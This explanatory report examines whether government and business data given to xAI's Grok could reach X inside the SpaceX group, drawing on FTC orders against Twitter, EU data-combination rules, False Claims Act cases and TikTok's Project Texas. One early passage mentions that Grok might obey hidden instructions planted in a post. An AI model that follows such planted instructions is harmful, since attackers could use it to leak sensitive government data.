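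The Pentagon did not publicly defend the contract. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that a spokesperson said the department replies to members of Congress directly, and that xAI did not respond. The department had signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Warren had not written about those. She considered xAI's "uniquely troubling" because Musk had worked in the White House.

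In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote again in March, this time citing reports of objections inside the government. According to those reports, a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA) found security concerns with Grok that other models did not share, GSA also raised concerns, and the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI resigned after their warnings about Grok received little attention. These accounts are second-hand, from *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), published by Warren's office.

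The NSA's objection would carry the most weight if outsiders knew what it was. "Security concerns" could mean that Grok sends data somewhere it shouldn't, or that an attacker can easily manipulate it. The two can overlap, for example when a model obeys hidden instructions in a post. On a classified network with no internet connection, though, someone would probably have to carry the data out for it to reach X.

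Warren asked for the agreement, the Pentagon's communications with xAI and the safeguards against leaks by March 30. The Pentagon went ahead, and in May xAI became one of seven companies to deploy on its classified networks, according to Reuters. The Department of Veterans Affairs, however, turned down xAI's bid to build a product on Grok that spring because, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, the chatbot had not met its requirements.

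### Penalties for a false account

If a provider lies to reviewers, the government can sue it under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false statements to get federal money. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2021 the Justice Department said it would use the act against contractors that misstated their cybersecurity, and it has since settled several cases.

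| Company | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Health Services | $930,000 (2022) | Left scans of patients' records on a drive that non-clinical staff could open, among other failures |
| Verizon | $4.1 million (2023) | Sold agencies an internet service that did not fully meet three required controls |
| Health Net Federal Services and its parent, Centene | $11.3 million (2025) | Certified security compliance for a military health contract while leaving known flaws unfixed |
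| MORSECORP | $4.6 million (2025) | Used an outside email host without ensuring that it met FedRAMP Moderate standards, and overstated its own security score |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million (2025) | Did defence work on an internal system that lacked required controls |

None of these five cases involved a company passing government data to an affiliate. Centene appears in the table because it had taken on its subsidiary's liabilities. The Comprehensive Health Services case comes closest, since the complaint was that employees of one company could see files they didn't need.

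People accused of misleading reviewers can face criminal charges. Dudley and Burke report that prosecutors have indicted a former Accenture employee, accusing her of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Dudley and Burke found no public sign of a case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in authorizing GCC High.

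A False Claims Act case over Grok would depend on what SpaceXSI had told the government. If its security plan denied any connection to X and investigators found one, the denial could support a claim. If the plan described the connection accurately, there would be no false statement to base a claim on, even if the official who signed it had not read that page.

The price also matters because courts usually base the loss on what the government paid, and triple damages on 42 cents would be $1.26. The penalty for each false claim, roughly $14,000 to $29,000 at 2025 rates, would exceed the damages. This weakens one of the act's best features, a reward of up to 30% of the recovery for an employee who reports the fraud. An engineer at SpaceXSI who knew of an undisclosed link to X would have far more to gain by reporting it under the Pentagon's contract than under a civilian agency's.

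## What happened when regulators policed data use inside one company?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against deceptive business practices, and since 2011 it has supervised how X, formerly Twitter, handles its users' data. In those 15 years the company misused login details for advertising, paid a penalty and changed owners. The orders, testimony and court filings show in unusual detail what a regulator can learn about data that never leaves a company.

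### How login details reached the advertising system

After hackers broke into Twitter's internal systems, the FTC accused the company in 2011 of failing to protect private information. Twitter accepted a consent order, a settlement that the regulator can enforce with penalties. For 20 years, the company had to run a security programme and could not misrepresent how well it protected users' nonpublic information. An independent firm had to assess the programme every two years for the first decade.

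Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure accounts, for instance by sending a code when somebody logged in. It also sold a service that let advertisers upload customer details, such as email addresses, and show advertisements to the Twitter users who matched. From about May 2013 to September 2019, this service used contact details that people had given only for security. In a joint comment published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads (2026), 15 consumer and privacy groups said this affected more than 140 million people.

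Advertisers never saw the details, and Twitter disclosed the problem itself in October 2019. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which asks the FTC to end its supervision, attributes the problem to engineering that "failed to adequately segregate data". The procurement officer's draft could reach X in much the same way, through a shared system at SpaceX, without anyone deciding to send it.

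The 2011 order was in force throughout, but there is no public record of its assessors finding the misuse. They were assessing a security programme, which is mainly meant to keep intruders out, whereas this data moved between two of Twitter's own systems.

An outsider could have found this use of data. In 2018, researchers from Northeastern University and Princeton gave Facebook a phone number solely for login codes, then posed as an advertiser and uploaded the same number. Within weeks, Facebook had matched it to the account. Business customers of Grok could try something similar on X with email addresses they had given only to SpaceXSI. They would need a lot of addresses because platforms usually hide very small matches, and the test would detect only the matching of addresses for advertising.

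In May 2022 the Justice Department sued Twitter on the FTC's behalf. It alleged that Twitter had broken the 2011 order by telling users that it collected their contact details for security, without mentioning advertising. Twitter settled at once for $150 million, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. The settlement came nine years after the misuse began and equaled about 11 days of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or a little over a dollar for each person affected.

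### What the 2022 order added

The settlement replaced the 2011 order with a more detailed one, which runs until 2042, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Twitter could no longer use the old security details for advertising, and it had to let people secure their accounts without giving a phone number.

The order also governs new uses of data. Before the company launches or changes any product that handles personal information, it must assess the risk. If the risk is material, it must write a privacy review that records the setting in which it collected the data, what it told users, who else will receive the data, and what limits follow. One senior officer, or a team of at most five, must answer for every decision to collect, use or share the data. A manager who wanted to use login phone numbers in the advertising system would now have to record that people had provided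 them for security.

An independent assessor approved by the FTC examines the programme after the first year and every two years after that. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers tell it or withhold its documents from the FTC. The FTC can demand records, depositions or sworn answers at any time, and the company has 14 days to respond. Grok's business customers have no comparable power to demand information.

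But the order is poorly suited to X's present place in the SpaceX group. The programme and the assessments cover the company, its successors and, with some exceptions, any business it controls. That made sense in 2022, when Twitter was at the top of its own small group. xAI took over X's parent in 2025, so X does not control the AI developer, and the order doesn't list parents or sister companies. If X had bought xAI instead, Grok's consumer data might well have come under the programme.

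The order still covers X's side of a transfer. When X gives SpaceXSI a user's date of birth, location or protected posts, it discloses personal information, so it should have assessed the risk first. The order's definition of personal information doesn't cover public posts, the main material that X supplies for training Grok. It doesn't cover the procurement officer's price ceiling either, because the order protects information about individual consumers.

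### The new owner

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, less than four weeks before the November 22 deadline to set up the programme. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9 and the chief privacy officer on November 10, while the general counsel's post was vacant. Half the staff left or lost their jobs within weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). The order requires the company to report on the programme to its board every quarter, and Musk had become the only director, so those reports would have gone to him.

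Twitter's assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY), planned to start work on site in January 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) summarises EY partner David Roque's testimony about what happened next. In December the company told EY that it lacked the staff to help. EY kept asking at least once a week. In February the company offered March 15 instead, about ten weeks before the end of the period EY had to assess, and EY resigned. Roque said that departures had left few people who could explain the safeguards, and that EY wondered whether anyone could sign the usual letter vouching for the company's account.

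Roque also supported a complaint that X has made ever since. He testified that FTC staff had given EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out and had suggested, before it began work, that it would find deficiencies. X is right to object, because a regulator that does this weakens the independence its many rules are meant to protect. But Roque attributed EY's resignation to the timetable, the shortage of staff and the turnover among executives.

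Meanwhile, the FTC sent three demand letters in the five months before the takeover, and then 17 more containing over 200 separate demands. One passage of X's petition describes these as more than 200 letters. FTC staff also questioned five former employees because nearly everyone responsible for privacy or security had left, as Fortune (2023) reported from the government's court filing. In the same filing, quoted in Axios' *DOJ* (2023), the government argued that Musk had sometimes directed employees in ways that "may have jeopardized data privacy and security".

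The most serious incident began when Musk invited outside writers to examine Twitter's internal communications for the posts known as the Twitter Files. The FTC investigated reports that the writers would have unrestricted access to the company's systems and data. In February 2024 Lina Khan, then FTC chair, wrote to House Republicans that Musk had told employees to do things that would have violated the order, but long-serving security staff had stepped in. According to the Sun Journal, the writers got no direct access and worked through employees who opened the systems for them. Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) noted that the investigation was still open.

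The separation held because a few experienced people were willing to resist the owner at a company that had just lost half its staff. The federal order probably helped them, since it gave them a better reason to refuse than merely thinking the instruction unwise. A SpaceXSI engineer who received a similar instruction about a business customer's files could cite only the contract, and its clause on affiliates is ambiguous.

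X presents the same events as an attack on the press. In December 2022 the FTC told the company to identify every journalist it had given access to internal files, and named four of them. It also asked who had approved the access, how they had granted it, and for what purpose. Most of this follows from the order, which requires X to identify outsiders who receive personal data. The question about purpose came closer to editorial matters, and X had some reason to find it intrusive.

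In July 2023 X asked the court that had approved the settlement to end it and to excuse Musk from testifying. The Justice Department argued that the court could not lift an FTC order, and the court ruled against X.

### What the next assessor found

The FTC approved another firm, FTI Consulting, which has completed two assessments. By X's account, the second covered May 2023 to May 2025, and FTI reviewed documents, interviewed staff and tested samples. FTI concluded that X had "implemented and maintained" the programme the order requires, and found no material noncompliance.

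This is good evidence that the company rebuilt what it had lost in 2022. FTI was not allowed to take managers at their word, and the FTC can read its working papers. The public, however, has only the quotations X selected. X blacked out parts of the petition and asked the FTC to keep one supporting exhibit entirely confidential. The order also requires assessors to list any gaps and weaknesses, even those short of material noncompliance, and X doesn't disclose whether FTI listed any.

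The finding is also limited because FTI saw almost nothing of the merged group. X's parent became part of xAI two months before the assessment period ended, and SpaceX bought xAI a little over eight months after it ended. The next assessment, for the two years to May 2027, would be the first to cover a full period with X in the group. X has asked the FTC to end the order by December 31, 2026, citing the cost of preparing for that assessment.

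### The petition to end the order

X filed its petition on May 15, 2026. The FTC can end an order if changes of fact or law, or the public interest, require it, and X argues that both grounds apply.

X first argues that the company that signed the order no longer exists, because Twitter, Inc. has merged into X Corp., the old board is gone, and everyone responsible for the misuse has left. Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, replies for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that a company should not escape its obligations by changing its name. Democratic senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden add in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that X kept Twitter's users and their data, and that the order expressly binds successors. X's main precedent doesn't help it much. In 1995 the FTC lifted an order against the publisher that had become DC Comics, but the 15 groups found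 that it did so under a policy for competition orders that were more than 20 years old. That order had been in force for 35 years, compared with four for the 2022 order.

X also says that a court has removed the basis of the FTC's case. In January 2026 a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by users because Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the narrower question of whether the users could sue at all. The FTC's complaint concerned a slightly different issue, what Twitter told people when it asked for their phone numbers. The ruling still matters to customers because users have so far won nothing by suing over the conduct that cost Twitter $150 million in the FTC's case.

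X argues that the order is costly. Since 2022 it has spent about $15.6 million on lawyers and auditors, plus 13,000 hours of staff time that it values at $1 million. The total is roughly $4 million a year, which is not trivial, but Musk knew about the order when he bought the company. The staff time also undercuts X's claim that the order holds back American leadership in AI by taking engineers away from their work, because 13,000 hours over four years is the work of fewer than two full-time employees.

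On AI, X has more support in policy. The White House's AI Action Plan directs the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation, and the FTC has already set aside one against Rytr, an AI writing service. X describes itself as "at the center of a family of companies" that includes xAI and SpaceX, and warns that a hostile FTC could use the order as leverage over all of them. The 15 groups see the same ties as grounds for keeping the order, since a company that needs personal data to build models has a new reason to misuse it. The order doesn't stop X from training models.

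X says that other laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act, already require most of what the order does. This is partly true of the risk reviews. But those laws don't give the FTC an assessor it has approved, or entitle it to sworn answers within 14 days. If the order ended, the FTC would have to build a new case before it could penalise X for any further misuse.

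Free speech is the most popular argument among X's supporters. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) backs the petition on grounds of free expression and due process. William Barr, a former attorney general, called the FTC's enforcement "weaponized", according to MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026), which counted nearly 80 comments. The senators point out that the order does not regulate what X may publish or remove. That answers the objection to the order's content, but not the objection to the FTC's broad power to demand information. The FTC could narrow that power, for instance by requiring a stated link to personal data, without changing the assessments. X has not proposed this and asks only for the order to end, now or by the end of the year.

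Twelve states led by Iowa support X's petition to end the FTC order (MediaPost, *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*, 2026). The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) opposes it, warning that ending the order would look like another political favour to people connected with the Trump administration. Others care more about the FTC's general practice than about X. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, questions why orders last 20 years by default. TechFreedom, a think tank, wants the FTC to write general rules on consent orders before it changes this one, partly to protect the agency from charges of favouritism.

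The FTC (2026) took comments on the petition until July 2 and said its commissioners would then vote. The law gives it 120 days from filing to decide, and that period ended on September 12, 2026. No decision appears to have become public by early December. The law does not automatically grant a petition when the deadline passes, so the order should still bind X.

It would be unwise to count on the FTC's order against X for long. The FTC had only two commissioners when X filed its petition, and under a Supreme Court ruling described in Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*, they no longer serve independently of the president. But in December 2025 the FTC refused a similar petition from the company behind SpyFone, a phone-monitoring app, and held that a company's complaint about the cost of terms it had accepted was not enough reason to grant one.

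### Europe's bans on combining data

European regulators have dealt more directly with data passing between sister services, mostly at Facebook's parent, now called Meta.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission, which reviews large mergers, that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information, which was less than two days of the company's revenue, but left its approval of the merger in place. Here too the phone number linked two sets of records, and a work email address could similarly link an officer's Grok and X accounts.

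In February 2019, Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites with users' Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed, and to let people who refused keep using Facebook. It imposed no fine. Facebook fought the order in court, and in July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when judging whether a company has abused its market power. The court also held that users who refuse data uses a service doesn't need must be able to keep using it. The authority closed the case in October 2024, more than five and a half years after the order, once Meta had changed its account settings and dropped its appeal.

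The EU's Digital Markets Act turned this approach into a general rule. Since March 2024, Article 5(2) has barred the largest platforms, which the act calls gatekeepers, from combining personal data across their services without the user's consent. Regulators don't have to show that the company deceived anyone or abused its power. Meta responded by asking Facebook and Instagram users to either accept the combination or pay for an ad-free version. In April 2025 the Commission decided this was not a real choice and fined Meta €200 million, about half a day of its revenue. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer a free version with less personalised advertising.

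Google, Microsoft and ByteDance are also gatekeepers, so the rule covers most of the groups that resemble SpaceX. It doesn't cover SpaceX through X, because the Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X's social network.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees X under the GDPR because X has its European base in Dublin, acted faster than any of the others. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made that commitment permanent. The commitment covered only those posts and did not settle whether X may use Europeans' posts for training in general. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025, two weeks after X's parent joined xAI. The inquiry had not produced a result when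 the 15 groups cited it in July 2026.

If the inquiry goes against X, common ownership could lead to a larger fine. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and EU courts calculate that limit on the whole economic group, which could now mean all of SpaceX.

### Which of these tools would help a business customer?

| Tool | Example | What it does well | Where it falls short |
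|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty after the fact | Twitter, $150 million; Facebook, €110 million | Needs no permanent supervision | Comes years late and costs the company days of revenue |
| Standing assessment | The 2022 Twitter order | Lets the regulator ask questions under oath | Depends on the regulator's interest, and stops at businesses X controls |
| Ban on combining data without consent | Germany's Facebook case; Article 5(2) | Applies before the data moves | Binds only some companies, which then argue over what consent means |
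| Urgent court action | Ireland and Grok, 2024 | Worked within days | Covered a single batch of posts |

The ban is the best of these against a decision by a common owner, because accurately describing the transfer in a policy or a security plan doesn't make it lawful. But somebody still has to notice the transfer, and a standing assessment helps with that. In 2022 the FTC learned of the plan for outside writers because it was already watching the company and the press had reported the plan. A regulator that could only issue fines would have started later, with no assessor and no duty on the company to answer.

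Companies can also dispute ongoing supervision for years. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in November 2026 that the court, not the FTC, has authority over Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement with the agency.

Almost all of these protections belong to individuals. The FTC's order protects "an individual consumer", the GDPR protects living people, and Article 5(2) protects the personal data of a platform's users. These rules give an agency's employees rights over their own names and login details, but they give the agency no rights over data about its price ceiling or its reasons for preferring a supplier.

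The Digital Markets Act has one rule close to what the procurement officer needs. Article 6(2) forbids a gatekeeper to use the non-public data of its business users to compete with them. A shop that sells through a gatekeeper's marketplace can rely on this rule if the marketplace uses the shop's sales data to launch a rival product. But the rule protects businesses that use a platform to serve their own customers, and an agency buying satellites does not do that. It also applies only to services that the Commission has listed, and the original list of 22, published in September 2023, included no cloud service or AI assistant.

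## What did TikTok's plan to wall off American data show?

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, also builds large AI models, including Doubao. Between 2020 and 2022, TikTok offered the US government a plan to rebuild its American service so that ByteDance could not freely access US users' data. The plan, which TikTok called Project Texas, is one of the most detailed public designs for keeping a company's data away from its parent.

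The dispute began when ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017. It moved the app's users to TikTok the following year. US officials feared that China's government would use ByteDance to collect data on Americans and to influence what they watched. Chinese law can oblige a company to hand over data and to keep the request secret. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. TikTok sued, and the two sides paused the case to negotiate. TikTok submitted its final draft agreement in August 2022. The US government never signed it, but TikTok carried out parts of it.

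### How the separation was meant to work

TikTok executives explained the plan to academics and policy researchers in January 2023. In *Project Texas*, Perault and Sacks (2023) published an account based on their notes. Perault's research centre had received money from TikTok, but the account largely matches the later court record.

TikTok moved the staff who handled US users' data or moderated their videos into a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), with its own engineers, lawyers and personnel department. Under the draft agreement, USDS would have three directors with no ties to ByteDance, and the US government could reject its directors, managers and other hires. The American cloud company Oracle would host the US service and store its data. The table shows what ByteDance could still receive, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (D.C. Circuit,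 2024).

| Type of data | What it covered | Could ByteDance receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | US users' personal information, such as passwords and content they had not made public | Only under special access rules |
| Excepted | Data that users had agreed to share, certain defined data fields, and encrypted identifiers for directing traffic | Yes |
| Public | Videos and anything else that users had made public | Yes |

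Some American data had to leave the US because TikTok is a global service. If somebody in France likes an American's video, or the American deletes it, TikTok's systems abroad must be updated. Oracle would route all US traffic through its own cloud, monitor outgoing data using automated checks and human spot checks, and block unexpected connections. The spot checks would probably miss a handful of improper transfers because they would cover only a sample.

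ByteDance's engineers would keep writing most of the software. They would submit it at secure sites where Oracle and a second inspector could read it. Oracle would digitally sign the code it approved, and unsigned code would not run. A separate monitor and auditors would report to the government, which could order a temporary shutdown that TikTok called a "kill switch".

TikTok said the plan cost $1.5 billion to set up and would cost between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. With 170 million US users, the running cost is about $4 to $6 per user per year, and roughly 200 times what X says it spends on complying with its FTC order. Much of the work was duplicated, because TikTok would often have to hire one person for the global company and another for USDS.

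TikTok also planned to remove the broad clause in its privacy policy that let it share data with affiliates. Perault and Sacks note that the FTC could then treat a transfer to ByteDance outside the stated exceptions as a broken promise to consumers. X and SpaceXSI could make the same change at almost no cost.

### What reached ByteDance anyway

Evidence that data kept moving comes mainly from the press and former employees. Forbes reported that ByteDance fired four internal auditors in 2022 for tracking journalists through their internet addresses. It also reported that ByteDance employees had misused US data after USDS began work, and that recordings of meetings showed ByteDance still had considerable influence over USDS. A congressional committee listed reports that TikTok had stored Americans' Social Security numbers on servers in China.

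The account most relevant to other companies is of user data reaching ByteDance through an office chat program. It comes from a sworn declaration by David Newman, a senior national security official at the Justice Department, in the *Joint Appendix* (2024) from TikTok's U.S. Supreme Court case. People who knew TikTok's operations had told investigators that its staff used Lark, a program made by ByteDance and run on servers in China. When American employees needed help with a problem, they pasted users' details into the chat, where ByteDance's staff in China could read them. TikTok started a project in about 2022 to find and remove this data.

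If the account is right, data could reach the parent company without anyone ordering a transfer or breaking into anything. Guarding a database does little good if the engineers who use it discuss its contents in the parent company's chat program. Newman did not name the witnesses, so outsiders can't judge how reliable they were.

TikTok replied that it stored sensitive US data in the United States and controlled access to it, that its current app could only estimate a user's location, and that it collected phone contacts only from users who agreed. It could also fairly argue that these incidents did not test the whole design, because nobody had signed the agreement. Newman accepted that ByteDance at the time had no obligation to the government to guarantee USDS's independence. The appeals court said that its decision did not depend on the press reports. The public record contains evidence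 that ByteDance's staff could see Americans' data, but no proof that China's government obtained it from them.

### The Irish decision

A European investigation produced firmer findings. On May 2, 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which oversees both TikTok and X in Europe, announced that it had fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China and failing to explain the transfers properly. The case was mainly about remote access, and Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) calls it the first enforcement decision on international transfers to concern remote access rather than storage. Under this reasoning, a company that keeps its data on European servers can still transfer that data to China by letting an engineer there open it.

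TikTok told the inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025, more than three and a half years after the inquiry began, it told the regulator that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that some had been stored there, according to TechRadar's *TikTok hit by a €530 million fine in the EU*. TikTok said it had since deleted the data, and the regulator said it was considering further action.

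TikTok disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal, arguing that the regulator had not fully considered Project Clover, its €12 billion programme for protecting European data. That objection has some force if the new safeguards work, but the storage error is still hard to explain away. TikTok may well have believed its original answer. If so, it didn't know where its own data was, even though the investigation gave it every reason to check. The regulator learned the truth only because TikTok looked again and reported it.

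### Why the US government refused

By March 2023 the government had told TikTok that it would accept only a sale, and that the source code and the development of the algorithm also had to move out of China. Newman wrote in his declaration that the most fundamental reason was that the draft still let some US users' data flow to China and let ByteDance's executives direct TikTok's American business.

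The amount of code also made it hard to check whether ByteDance was complying. ByteDance told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years even if ByteDance stopped changing it, and ByteDance changed it constantly.

TikTok also depended on its parent's engineers. TikTok's witnesses said ByteDance would remain "completely in control" of developing the code, including the system that recommends videos. USDS could decide when to run a new version, but it couldn't write one without ByteDance. TikTok's lawyers had stressed this dependence to show that a sale was impractical, which made it harder to argue that USDS would be independent.

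Newman also objected that monitors could not tell a proper transfer from an improper one. Oracle might see a permitted file go to ByteDance, but it could not see what ByteDance did with the file afterwards or whether a Chinese official had asked for it. Removing names did not reassure him either, and he cited a 2019 study which estimated that 15 demographic details would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

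The kill switch depended on the same ability to detect a breach. The government could have used it only for certain listed failures, such as running unreviewed code or not paying Oracle. A belief among its intelligence agencies that China had access to the data would not have been enough.

Newman contrasted this with agreements that the government does accept. If a Chinese investor buys a business near a military base, officials can require a fence, a guard and a visitor log, and check all three. He argued that no rule this simple was possible for TikTok, because the company would not agree to stop sending user data to Beijing to train its algorithm.

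### TikTok's answer and the courts

TikTok's expert, Christopher Simkins, had represented the Justice Department on the committee that reviews foreign investments, and had designed code reviews for the government. He called the comparison with Windows misleading because the 2 billion lines covered the entire service, including its servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. Reviewers scan the code automatically instead of reading every line by hand, compare borrowed parts with the public originals, and afterwards check only what has changed. Oracle had committed to finishing the first review in 180 days.

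Simkins also said that Newman had overstated the data flows. Under the draft, even anonymised user data counted as protected. TikTok would send identifiers such as phone numbers only after hashing them with a secret key, and the government would approve the rules for any release of protected data. Anyone with the key could try every possible phone number until the hashes matched, so the hashing would protect the numbers only if ByteDance never got the key.

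Simkins was persuasive about the code, and network controls would also have caught many transfers that a code review missed. His answer to the problem of purpose was weaker. Fewer and better-documented releases would give a monitor less to check, but once ByteDance had received data for an approved reason, the monitor would still have to trust it to use the data only for that reason.

The courts did not settle which side was right. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the US market. It said it had "no doubt" the plan would reduce the government's concerns to some extent, but it treated the disagreements over code, anonymisation and USDS's independence as matters of judgement, and it deferred to the government's judgement on national security.

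In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, without a dissent. The justices relied only on the danger of data collection and applied a less demanding test than the appeals court had. Under that test, the government did not have to choose the option that restricted speech least, so the availability of Project Texas could not defeat the law. The justices also stressed that their holding was narrow. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, came closest to ruling on the plan itself. He thought the government had been right to reject the alternatives and that TikTok's size and complexity might make violations impossible to detect. He called his observations tentative because the court had only two weeks to consider the case.

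The government persuaded the courts that it was entitled not to risk relying on Project Texas, but neither court found that the plan would have failed.

### The 2026 joint venture

ByteDance completed a deal on January 22, 2026, a year after the law's original deadline. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, took over data protection, algorithm security and content moderation in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%.

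ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third. Together they own about half, though some of the affiliates are American and ByteDance doesn't necessarily control them. The venture has a seven-member board.

The other important link is the recommendation algorithm, which the joint venture licenses from ByteDance. TikTok told its staff that the venture would retrain it on US users' data in Oracle's cloud, according to TechInformed. If ByteDance only delivers software and gets nothing back, this is much safer than training in Beijing. But the law forbids any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, so the licence is open to dispute. The law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump approved this one.

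Fortune (2026) describes the venture as largely following Project Texas, with ownership as the main difference. That difference matters because ByteDance no longer owns the company that guards the data. FDD, a Washington policy institute that had backed the law in court, argues in *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that the deal gives ByteDance a way into the new operation. Oracle was to have been the outside inspector, but it now owns part of the business it inspects.

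### What applies to an AI service

Project Texas failed because of fears about a foreign government, and the comparison with SpaceX is weakest on this point. Newman explained that the government makes agreements with foreign-owned contractors when it believes they want to keep their contracts and so have a commercial reason to comply. SpaceXSI also has that reason, US courts have jurisdiction over its managers, and no law orders them to hand customers' data to X in secret. But the profit motive is less reassuring within a corporate group. If a procurement officer's price ceiling could help SpaceX win a satellite contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the risk of losing the income from one agency's Grok subscription would do little to deter its misuse.

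The problem of purpose does apply to SpaceXSI and X. If SpaceXSI sent X a flagged conversation so that investigators there could trace an abusive account, a monitor would see an approved transfer but could not tell whether somebody also passed the price ceiling to the bid team. The problem with office software applies too. A customer could reasonably ask whether SpaceXSI's engineers share a chat program, ticket system or file store with X's, and whether people may paste customers' text into it.

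A live social feed must constantly exchange data with the rest of the network, whereas a model in a separate government cloud can answer a question without sending the customer's text anywhere else. That allows the kind of simple rule Newman wanted, under which a monitor treats any customer text that leaves the cloud as a breach, whatever the reason. If Grok may freely send queries to X, that rule no longer works, and the monitor, like Oracle, has to try to work out which of the permitted messages contain something they shouldn't.
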